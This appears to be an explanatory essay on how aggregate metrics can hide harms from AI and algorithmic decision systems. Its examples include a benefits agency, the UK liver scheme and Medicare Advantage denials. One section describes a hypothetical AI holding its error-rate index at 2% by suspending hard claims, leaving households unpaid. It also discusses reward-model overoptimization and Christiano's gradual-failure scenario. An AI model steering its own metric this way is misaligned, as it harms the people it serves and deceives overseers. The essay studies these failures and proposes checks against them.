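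A benefits agency could make the same mistake in either direction. Offices with many irregular earners might be short of staff and make more errors with everybody's payments. In the two-office example, the office with few irregular earners makes three times as many errors, which looks reassuring, but irregular earners could still have an error rate of 20%.

### When gains for most people offset losses for a few

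The bounds describe the worst case, but more ordinary changes can also go unseen. Suppose an update makes the AI give more weight to last month's earnings. Those earnings predict this month's well for a salaried family but poorly for a seasonal worker.

| Households | Wrong payments before | Error rate before | Wrong payments after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with irregular earnings | 100 | 2% | 600 | 12% |
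| 95,000 others | 1,900 | 2% | 1,425 | 1.5% |
| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 2,025 | 2.03% |

Errors among irregular earners are six times as common as before, but the index has barely moved. The 25 extra errors would not stand out in the monthly count either, because it would typically vary by about 44 through chance alone if errors were independent.

Because there are 19 other households for each one with irregular earnings, a tiny improvement for the majority can cancel out a large loss for the minority in the index. A fall of about half a percentage point for everyone else offsets a rise of 10 points for irregular earners. Even if the rate for the others stayed at 2%, the rate for irregular earners could climb to 22% before the index reached its 3% limit.

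Errors can also pile up on the same households over time. An index of 2% in every month of a year means 24,000 wrong payments. The distribution could range from twelve in a row for the same 2,000 households to one each for 24,000 different households. The monthly index would be the same in both cases, although a family could lose its home after twelve wrong payments in a row, while a single one is more likely to be a nuisance.

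### When the mix of cases changes

An average can improve while every kind of case gets worse. Suppose the agency sorts its claims into simple and complex ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in simple claims | 1% | 1.2% |
| Error rate in complex claims | 10% | 11% |
| Complex claims as a share of all claims | 20% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | 2.8% | 1.7% |

The overall error rate fell from 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) to about 1.7% (0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 11%). It fell even though accuracy got worse for both kinds of claim, because the more error-prone kind became much rarer. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) treats it and the ecological fallacy as parts of a single question about how far group figures reflect relationships at a finer level.

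One remedy is to recalculate the overall error rate using the new error rates and the old mix of claims. With 20% complex claims, this gives 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 11%, or about 3.2%, which is over the limit even though the published figure is comfortably under it.

The published figure is accurate, since fewer claims in every hundred went wrong. Whether claimants are better off depends on why complex claims became rarer. If the AI began rejecting them at the start, or the online form became so difficult that people gave up, the index improved because the agency stopped paying the people it had served worst.

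Breaking the total down can also mislead. Suppose the agency reclassifies 15 of every 20 complex claims as simple and changes nothing else. If those 15 had an error rate of 9%, they are easier than the average complex claim but much harder than the average simple one. The error rate for simple claims therefore rises from 1% to 2.3%, and the rate for the remaining complex claims rises from 10% to 13%. Both groups look worse, although the AI has treated every household as before, and the total correctly stays at 2.8%.

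### When speed pays for errors

A composite index similarly lets a gain on one indicator offset a loss on another. The payments agency's index stood at 77, with green starting at 75. Suppose the AI now acts on a change in earnings within two days instead of four. The speed score rises from 80 to 100 and, with a weight of 0.2, adds 4 points to the index. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4, so a 10-point drop in its score cancels that gain. On the agency's scale, a drop of that size means accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97%. The index stays in the green at 77, but another 1,000 payments a month are wrong.

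Under these weights, paying families two days sooner therefore offsets 1,000 wrong payments. A legislature might accept that trade-off, but it probably never saw it stated that way. The families who get their money sooner also may not be the ones who get the wrong amount.

The composite can also stay green when the error rate is above the 3% limit on the headline number. If decisions take two days, accuracy could fall to 96.5% and the composite would be exactly 75, which is still green. In that case 3.5% of payments would be wrong, and the error rate among irregular earners could be as high as 70%.

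Some designers multiply the scores instead of adding them, using a weighted geometric mean, so that one very low score drags down the whole index. This does little about a modest loss. Here, the fall in accuracy to 97%, together with the gain in speed, would lower a multiplied index only from 76.9 to 76.2. A simpler protection is to give accuracy its own limit and withhold the green rating whenever the agency breaches it, whatever the other scores are.

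### Younger patients and the UK's liver score

Deaths on the UK's liver waiting list fell after a scoring formula began to guide who was offered many of the donated livers, but the gap between younger and older patients' waits grew. The formula is a statistical regression, much simpler than most modern AI, but judging either by totals alone can miss a gap like this.

The National Liver Offering Scheme started in March 2018. Until then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. Under the scheme, when a liver is donated after brain death, a formula uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to predict how long each patient would live with that liver and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer. Centres still choose who receives livers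 donated after circulatory death.

Overall results were good in the first two years. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that fewer patients died waiting, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant was no worse. Later results look less impressive in selected annual figures from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

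| Adults who joined the list in | Died, or left the list because their condition worsened, within a year | Had a transplant within a year | Still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

The pandemic disrupted 2020/21. By 2023/24 the share who died or became too ill was below its old level again, but more people were still waiting after a year.

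BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By about 2023, the gap had grown to 156 days. The headline overstates the finding, because the gap roughly quadrupled but the wait did not.

A likely reason is that the formula counts survival only up to five years, because data for longer periods weren't readily available when its designers built it. For example, a hypothetical 30-year-old who would live three years without a transplant and forty with one would gain 37 years, but the formula can count at most two of them. A 65-year-old who would live six months without a transplant and fifteen years with one would gain 14.5 years, of which the formula can count 4.5. The formula therefore ranks the older patient first, although the younger one would gain far more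 life. A patient group warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

Researchers who modelled the score using data from Edinburgh's transplant unit found a median score of 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill on the usual severity scale. Predicted survival after a transplant was about 1,600 days for both groups. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger.

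Those last two figures are also the best defence of the score, because if the predictions are right, the older patients will die first. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the service must "prevent patients from dying on the liver transplant waiting list". Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would put another at a disadvantage. After 2018, death rates on the list became more equal across ages, while waiting times became less equal. Younger patients therefore became worse off relative to older patients in time spent waiting, and in everything that happens to a person during that time, but there is no clear evidence that they became more likely than older patients to die on the list.

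Waiting is itself a serious harm to the patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups accept that fewer people now die on the list, but report that some patients are too ill to work for years and some have thought of suicide. They want quality of life to count in deciding who gets the next liver. The objection to the five-year cap seems right to the extent that the scheme aims to maximise years of life. But lifting the cap would probably mean more deaths among older patients in the short run, and an average can't show whether that is a fair exchange.

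The scheme had a problem with cancer as well as age. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score during its first three years, excluding the pause for Covid. The formula predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) described this result in *The Lancet*. Patients with liver cancer made up about a fifth of the adults who joined the list in 2018/19, the year in which the share who died or became too ill fell to 6%. The service updated the formula in October 2022.

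The totals also can't separate the score's effect from that of other changes. The country moved from regional to national sharing of livers when it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this may account for some of the lives saved. The gap in waiting times may also understate the score's effect on younger patients. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the scheme's official review, says that the livers still under centres' control have given doctors some scope to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

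Of the 927 adults who joined the transplant list in 2023/24, 75 had, within a year, died or left because their condition worsened. Of the same 927, 82 were "variant syndrome" patients, a category that includes people listed for unbearable itching. From these totals alone, the rate among those 82 could be anything from 0% to 91%. NHS Blood and Transplant also publishes results by age, sex and type of patient, so nobody has to rely on the overall rate.

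According to PSC Support, the draft review recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in a revised scheme. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* listed work on the likely impact of the review's recommendations as still under way.

### What aggregates do better than breakdowns

The total is the best tool an oversight body has for detecting problems that affect everyone. As the synchrony formula implies, changes that everyone shares don't cancel out when added together. If a faulty update doubled the AI's error rate for every household, the index would rise from 2% to 4%, and the agency would know within a month.

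Totals are also less noisy than figures for small groups. Suppose staff recheck a random 2,000 payments each month, about 100 of which go to households with irregular earnings. If the true error rate is 2%, the estimate for all payments will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of it, but the estimate for irregular earners could easily be off by nearly 3 points. Staff couldn't detect a rise from 2% to 3% among irregular earners in a single month. They would probably detect a rise to 12%, because they would find about twelve errors where they expected two, so checking this group separately is still worthwhile. Noise is a bigger problem in very small groups. NHS Blood and Transplant tells readers to be cautious about its test of one-year results for patients aged 17 to 24, because more than half of the outcome counts behind it were below five.

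Small counts can also identify people. In a village with three self-employed fishermen, a published error rate for self-employed fishermen may reveal somebody's income to the neighbours. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that public health data group residents' outcomes by census area to protect privacy.

Totals also make agencies easier to compare. Two agencies may disagree about what counts as irregular earnings, but both can count their payments and errors. The comparison is fair only if their cases are similarly difficult or someone recalculates the totals using a common mix of cases.

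Finally, totals are hard to cherry-pick. With enough groups to choose from, an operator or a critic can find one that supports their case. If nothing is wrong and an analyst tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Huang gives a more extreme example, using a simulated map of 400 small areas across which two quantities had a correlation of +0.35. By grouping the areas into 20 connected zones in different ways, Huang could produce any correlation from −0.95 to +1.00.

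The overall mean stayed the same under every regrouping. Huang proves that, under general conditions, only statistics that depend on the overall mean alone stay fixed in this way, so measures of spread or association depend partly on how someone drew the groups. At least for a broad class of spatial data, there is much less room for manipulation when the person drawing the zones doesn't look at the results first. An oversight body can take a similar precaution by naming the groups it cares about, such as households with irregular earnings, before the agency calculates any of their error rates.

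## Whether the system is steering the number it is judged by

Naming the groups in advance makes it harder for people to pick flattering figures afterwards, but the AI can still influence a figure during the month. Suppose the benefits agency sets its AI to keep wrong payments under 3% and lets it hold back claims it can't verify. The error rate is then a steered index, one that the system acts to keep within limits. It could stay at 2% for a year while a great deal changed for the households claiming benefits.

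### The thermostat

A steered index has two parts:

index = outside pressure + corrective action

In a heated room, the outside pressure is the weather and the corrective action is the heating. If the room would be 8°C without heating on Monday and 2°C on Tuesday, heating it to 20°C adds 12 degrees on Monday and 18 on Tuesday. The room thermometer shows 20°C on both days, so you have to check how much gas the heating used to see that Tuesday was colder.

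Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, praised the US Federal Reserve by comparing inflation to the temperature in a room that had no thermostat before the mid-1980s and a fairly good one afterwards. In the 1990s the velocity of money, which is how often each dollar gets spent, climbed to nearly 20% above its trend and then fell back. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and raised it to 7.5% during the fall. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady, so a chart of inflation alone would have shown neither the swing in velocity nor the Fed's response.

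The economist Nick Rowe drew a statistical lesson from this in a blog post that The American Prospect quotes at length. In his example, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. Because the speed stays the same while the pedal and the slope change, the passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed.

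Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that keeps a variable steady against random disturbances. The variable had a correlation of 0.002 with the controller's output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, although both the output and the disturbance directly affect the variable. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999. Collecting more data wouldn't have helped, because the controller works by cancelling the disturbance's effect on the variable.

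A flat index can mean either that there was no pressure or that the system corrected for a lot of it. The index is still useful, since people benefit from steady conditions, as they do from a warm room in January. But an oversight body also needs to know what corrections the system made.

### How errors stay at 2% while households go unpaid

Suppose seasonal work picks up in the spring, and the earnings of the 5,000 irregular earners become harder to verify. The AI suspends the most doubtful claims. Half of them would have been paid wrongly and half correctly. Suspended claims aren't paid, so they drop out of the count.

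| Month | Errors if the AI paid everyone | Claims suspended | Payments made | Wrong payments | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| February | 2,480 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1,980 | 2% |
| March | 2,960 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 1,960 | 2% |
| April | 3,440 | 3,000 | 97,000 | 1,940 | 2% |

Without suspensions, the index would have reached 3.4% in April and broken the limit. With them, it stayed the same, and the number of wrong payments fell slightly. But if all the suspended households were owed something, 3,000 households got nothing in April and another 1,940 got the wrong amount. That is 4.9% of households, up from 2% in January, and about 1,500 more households than if the AI had paid everyone.

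This can happen without anyone intending it. Suspending a doubtful claim is a normal precaution against fraud, and some of the suspensions may be right. If caseworkers had instead settled the same 3,000 claims accurately within the month, the index would have been 1.9% and the dashboard would have looked almost the same, but nobody would have gone unpaid.

The agency can mislead itself too. *A hand on the thermostat* quotes Rowe's suggestion that central banks, by holding inflation at 2%, destroyed the signal they were supposed to act on. Similarly, a manager who used the error rate to decide how many caseworkers to hire would have seen no reason to hire any that spring.

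The system can also reach a limit on its corrections. Suppose the rules cap suspensions at 3,000 and the pressure adds another 1,000 errors in May. The index then jumps from 2% to just over 3% in one month, after four months in which it showed no sign of the pressure.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The thermostat argument is different from Goodhart's law, although people often treat it as an example of that law. Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", describes a measure that stops tracking what people wanted it to track. In the heated room, the thermometer still correctly reads 20°C, but the reading no longer gives information about the weather or the heating.

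The economist Charles Goodhart originally made the narrower claim that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Under Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

Both the thermostat argument and Goodhart's law apply to the suspended claims. The index is flat because the AI offsets the pressure. The AI does this by removing cases from the count, so the index no longer tracks whether households get the right money. If caseworkers had settled the claims instead, only the thermostat argument would apply.

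Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which a measure and a goal can separate.

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If the agency tries 20 settings of its AI on a sample and launches the one with the fewest errors, it should expect more errors in live use than in the test.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Some instruments read too low once the wind is stronger than they were built for, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage breaks down in a storm.
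- **Causal:** Pushing on the measure doesn't move the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of an automated scorer that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training an AI against that scorer produces longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals responds to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

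The regressional kind is the mildest, because the top scorer is usually still the best choice, though not as good as it looked. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it isn't Goodhart's law at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect isn't always mild and depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. The effect is weak if the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, but if enormous gaps are common enough, higher scores go with worse outcomes at the very top of the range.

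By these definitions, the suspended claims are a causal case if the agency set the 3% limit for itself, and closer to the cobra case if the oversight body imposed the limit and the agency responded to it. Redesigning the index may be enough in the first case, but in the second the agency's incentives also need attention.

### Calm numbers and growing danger in finance

Banks have long steered a risk index of their own, value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is £23 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

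Suppose a bank holds £1 billion of assets whose value typically moves by 1% a day. Assuming a normal distribution, its VaR is about £23 million. Markets then calm and the typical daily move halves to 0.5%. The bank can now hold £2 billion of the same assets with the same VaR, and if £23 million is its limit, it has a commercial reason to do so. A sudden 5% fall would now cost it £100 million instead of £50 million. If the bank has £80 million of capital to absorb losses, it would survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

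Something similar happened before the 2008 crisis, when markets were calm for several years, VaR estimates based on recent prices were low, and banks borrowed heavily to hold more assets. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov later used the term "volatility paradox" for the way low outside risk encourages borrowing, which leaves the financial system fragile when it looks safest. Low measured risk is a warning sign when debt is also rising, but not on its own, since a market can be calm without being fragile.

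Similarly, a family that covers the rent from savings while the payments it receives are suspended has no arrears, even as it loses the means to get through another month.

Official bodies have begun to apply this thinking to AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They rank the features of AI that could worsen such threats in order of importance, and put the difficulty of monitoring AI first. They also warn that when AI performs well in good times, people can come to trust it too much, which increases risk-taking and weakens oversight. AI that learns from past data may also cope badly with rare events missing from that data.

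Their third-ranked feature, that many firms may use similar models, resembles rising synchrony. Each firm could look safe on its own figures while all of them prepare to sell the same assets on the same day. This is more a hypothesis than a record of past events. The Systemic Risk Centre's *SRC research on AI and systemic risk* lists work suggesting that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make crises more frequent and severe.

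### Getting what can be measured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a much broader version of the argument in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but badly for goals like actually preventing crime, where people need to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Machine learning widens this difference because it can try an enormous number of strategies for any goal that can be scored.

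People will respond by building better proxies for what they care about, and this will work for a while. Christiano worries that improving the proxies will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will leave that to trial and error too, again with a measurable objective. Companies will look profitable, citizens will report feeling safe, and there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

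Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn a similar idea into an economic model. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

A caseworker can check the arithmetic of a payment in minutes, but it takes months to find out whether the payment kept a family housed. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If those shares were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 points, and at least 30% of tasks would be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, so that measured output rises while unnoticed failures accumulate.

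One good objection to these arguments is that people usually notice when a measure produces an absurd result. When the mathematician George Dantzig had an early IBM computer plan his diet, the plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, and he didn't follow it. YouTube at first recommended whatever got the most clicks, but later changed its algorithm. However, Dantzig could check the plan before following it, while the AI in the benefits agency acts before anyone can check, and the harm falls on 3,000 households that aren't in the index.

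Another objection is that maximising an imperfect measure isn't always harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which resources are limited and the measure omits some of the things that matter. Maximising the measure drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In one example, happiness and beauty matter equally but only happiness is scored. Maximising happiness leaves no beauty and a total value of about 4.25, which is a heavy loss for a world that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The harm depends on whether the omitted things were in decent shape at the start and matter enough that losing them would leave everyone worse off.

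Likewise, if the agency's old system was terrible, an AI that optimises only the error rate might still be an improvement. The result also describes what happens in the long run when a measure is pushed to its maximum. Holding errors at 2% puts less strain on everything else than driving them towards zero, at least until outside pressure rises.

A weakness of the economic model is that the widening gap follows largely from its assumption that checking depends on scarce human time. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing AI could narrow the gap. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that tasks without an objective measure of success are very hard to automate, in which case the work that is hardest to check would mostly stay with people. That offers little reassurance in the benefits case, where the agency can automate payments without ever measuring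 what they do for families. A better reply is that an oversight body can recheck a random sample instead of every case, provided a person can judge the outcome. A sample of 2,000 cases is about as precise for a million payments as for 100,000, so the amount of checking needn't grow with the amount of work AI does.

The worry seems well founded for a single agency, because it requires only that the agency have a target, a way to meet it, and something important that the target doesn't measure. The claim that whole societies will go wrong in this way is much more speculative.

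### Checks for steering

The agency should list every corrective action the AI can take that changes the index, such as suspending claims, asking for more documents or passing cases to staff, and plot the monthly totals beside the index. In the spring example, suspensions went from 0 to 1,000, 2,000 and then 3,000 while the index stayed at 2%, so the chart would have revealed the problem by March. It should also show how much more of each action the AI can still take. Rowe advises watching what happens on a really steep hill, when the driver already has the pedal on the floor. For the agency, that means watching the months when suspensions are near their cap or caseworkers have no spare hours.

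The oversight body needs to compare the index with some measures of difficulty that the AI can't influence, such as the number of seasonal jobs in the area. If those measures rise sharply while the index stays flat, either they don't affect errors or something is offsetting their effect. A corrective action that closely follows the measures while the index stays flat, as in Kennaway's simulation, suggests that the system is steering the index.

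It is harder to work out from such records how much each action changes the index. Rowe thinks that a statistical regression on both the pedal and the hills doesn't help, because the two move together, and that watching a clumsier driver doesn't help either. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through the algebra for a heated house and concludes the opposite, that a regression on both the outside temperature and the heating estimates their effects correctly as long as control is imperfect and there is enough data.

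The disagreement seems to be about why control is imperfect. In the house, the control errors are random, so they work like accidental experiments. An analyst can likewise learn from claims the AI suspends because of a random glitch. But if the AI suspends claims because of warning signs missing from the analyst's data, the regression could be badly wrong.

The monthly report should account for every household that was due a decision, including those that left the count. It should list each one as paid, suspended, closed or withdrawn, and the categories should add up to the number at the start. April's report would then show 97,000 paid and 3,000 suspended. The agency should also publish how long suspensions last and how they end. If most end with full back pay, the AI is delaying money that people were owed. If most end with evidence of fraud, the suspensions look much more justified.

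An oversight body should judge the system partly on outcomes that nobody has told the AI to improve, much as developers test a model on data they didn't use to train it. Rent arrears would be a good choice here. The agency can make the measure public, since secrecy would be hard to defend in a public service, but it shouldn't use the measure to train or tune the AI. If the error rate stays at 2% while arrears climb among the same households, the index is probably missing something.

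A measure kept apart in this way loses much of its usefulness once managers start adjusting the AI to improve its score on that measure. Using several measures reduces this problem, but as Neth points out, even a set of measures can miss things that matter if nobody can measure them.

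## Breaking the total down into groups

An oversight body can find some of what an index misses by calculating it separately for different groups. In American health insurance, an overall refusal rate of under 8% included rates of 65% and 54% for some very sick patients.

More than half of the people on Medicare now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must approve them in advance. They made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health research group KFF, compares the group's earlier figure for all services with findings by the inspector general of the US health department, whose office examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024.

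| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Average cost of a stay in traditional Medicare, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |
| All services (earlier data) | under 8% | | | |

Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, for more than 25 days on average. Rehabilitation facilities take people recovering from conditions such as strokes and brain injuries, and skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy. An initial denial delayed this care by five or six days on average.

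Of every 100 denials for skilled nursing, patients or their doctors appealed 18, and the insurers reversed about 17. Nobody knows how many of the other 82 were wrong, since the people who appealed may have had stronger cases.

The 12% denial rate for skilled nursing is an average. In HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), individual insurers' rates range from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. The overall rate is close to 11%, so nursing home residents can have made only a few per cent of the requests, and their 40% rate hardly affects the average.

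### Why the published metrics couldn't show this

A 2024 regulation requires insurers in Medicare Advantage and several other programmes to post prior authorisation figures on their websites. The first set, covering 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. As KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) points out, insurers don't have to give reasons for denials, and the figures combine all items and services except prescription drugs. A refused stay in a rehabilitation hospital therefore counts towards the same percentage as an approved scan.

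An overall denial rate can barely change while the rate for one type of care rises sharply. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for these three kinds of post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all services rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. If post-acute care made up 2% of requests (a hypothetical share), that 14-point rise would add only 0.28 points to the overall rate, close to the actual increase of 0.3 points.

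Insurers also have to publish only percentages, not the number of requests, which makes their figures hard to combine. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in 2025. That looks like a big increase from under 8%, but without counts KFF had to weight the insurers' percentages by enrolment. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One gets 2 million requests and denies 5%, and the other gets 500,000 and denies 20%. Weighted by members, the average denial rate is 12.5%, but the two insurers together denied 200,000 of 2.5 million requests, or 8%. KFF found earlier that insurers with more requests per member tend to deny a smaller share, so the weighting may account for part of the apparent increase.

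In April, KFF reported that UnitedHealthcare's website listed an approval rate of 95% for Medicare Advantage. In August, KFF put the parent company's denial rate for standard requests at 17%. Outsiders can't reconcile the two from the published percentages alone.

CMS, which runs Medicare, plans to collect a record of every request. Mulcahy (2025), in *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, invited insurers to join a voluntary pilot. The first data are expected in late 2026, and all plans are due to follow in 2027. Under the draft specification, each quarterly record would include the patient's Medicare number, diagnosis, treatment code, dates, decision and reason for denial, and each appeal would include the number of the original decision. CMS should be able to use the Medicare number to follow a person across requests and look up characteristics that the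 insurer doesn't report.

The draft has no standard field for the type of facility, though. It calls for a treatment code or, if there isn't one, a written description, so analysts might have to work out which requests were for rehabilitation hospitals. The inspector general has recommended standardised service types, but HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists the recommendation as unimplemented. KFF doesn't expect the new data to be available for several years.

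### The insurers' case

Insurers' allies object that the findings are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes Medicare Advantage, says in MedCity News' *OIG* (2026) that health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across all their markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage.

This is a fair point about the current level of denials, especially as the inspector general looked at a single month. But patients seeking rehabilitation would be no better off if the authorisations the insurers dropped were for treatments they nearly always approved. The Senate staff noted in 2024 that earlier cutbacks by the three largest insurers hadn't reduced the requirements for post-acute care.

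AHIP, the insurers' trade body, says the reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, AHIP's spokesman cited the inspector general's own earlier work, including an estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary.

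This objection is stronger, because a high denial rate isn't evidence of error if many of the requests are unnecessary. Most appeals over long-term hospitals and rehabilitation failed, which is consistent with the insurers' account, but that account doesn't explain why they reversed 95% of the appealed denials for skilled nursing. KFF suggests that an insurer may reverse a denial because the next stage is an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would count against the plan's quality rating. The original request may also have lacked documents. A reversal is therefore not always an admission of error. But if insurers pay for care mainly to avoid a review, patients with equally good cases are left without coverage simply because they didn't appeal.

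Unnecessary requests also wouldn't explain the differences between insurers unless some insurers received many more of them than others. CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, compared with 42% among the 16 smaller insurers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the reason for such differences is "unclear".

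### How much of this was AI?

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while the company was automating its reviews. In 2021 a company committee considered a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to the minutes, reviews were faster in early testing, and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate" because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model.

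In the same period, UnitedHealthcare handed its post-acute care to naviHealth, a sister company with an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the algorithm didn't decide on admissions.

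This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what share of the denials AI caused. Insurers say that a human reviewer makes every final denial on medical grounds, but the software could still influence those reviewers. CVS's reviewers, for example, could see what its tools recommended. Denials can also rise for reasons other than AI. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after its reviewers attended training sessions that stressed the cost of such care. The investigators had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests.

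The inspector general's later figures don't show whether algorithms led to more denials either. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials, compared with 95% of all appealed skilled nursing denials. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the care provider association LeadingAge, blames algorithms for the 97% rate, but it is barely higher than the overall rate. NaviHealth did deny more requests, at 14%, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors. Because these figures compare companies, they can't separate the effect of software from that of staff, instructions or the mix of patients.

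In July 2026 the Senate subcommittee was still asking UnitedHealthcare which AI tools it used. The draft fields for CMS's new data include whether an outside vendor took part in a decision, but not whether AI was used. The vendor field can't show this, because a vendor may use no AI and an insurer may run its own. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* reports that the House Ways and Means Committee approved the bill in July. The required count would not distinguish a tool that sorts the post from one that recommends a denial. It would be more useful to record what the tool recommended and whether the reviewer agreed.

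### Choosing groups and crossing them

Age, sex, ethnicity and disability are obvious places to start, because the law often protects them. But the largest gaps in the Medicare findings came from breakdowns by type of care and by whether the patient lived in a nursing home, not by those traits. An oversight body should therefore also choose groups by what people need, which service they use, where they live and what their circumstances are. For the payments agency in the invented case, these groups might be families with a disabled child, people on each type of benefit, people served by each local office, and households that have recently moved or have irregular earnings. Splitting cases by who or what made the decision would also be useful.

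The choice of denominator also matters. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable between 2019 and 2022, but the number of requests it put through prior authorisation rose by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means roughly 12% more denials per member. A dashboard should show denials per 1,000 members as well as denials per request.

Some problems appear only when analysts group households by two characteristics at once. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 households report their earnings by phone and the rest report them online.

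| Households | Number | Wrong payments | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings, by phone | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Irregular earnings, online | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |
| Regular earnings, by phone | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
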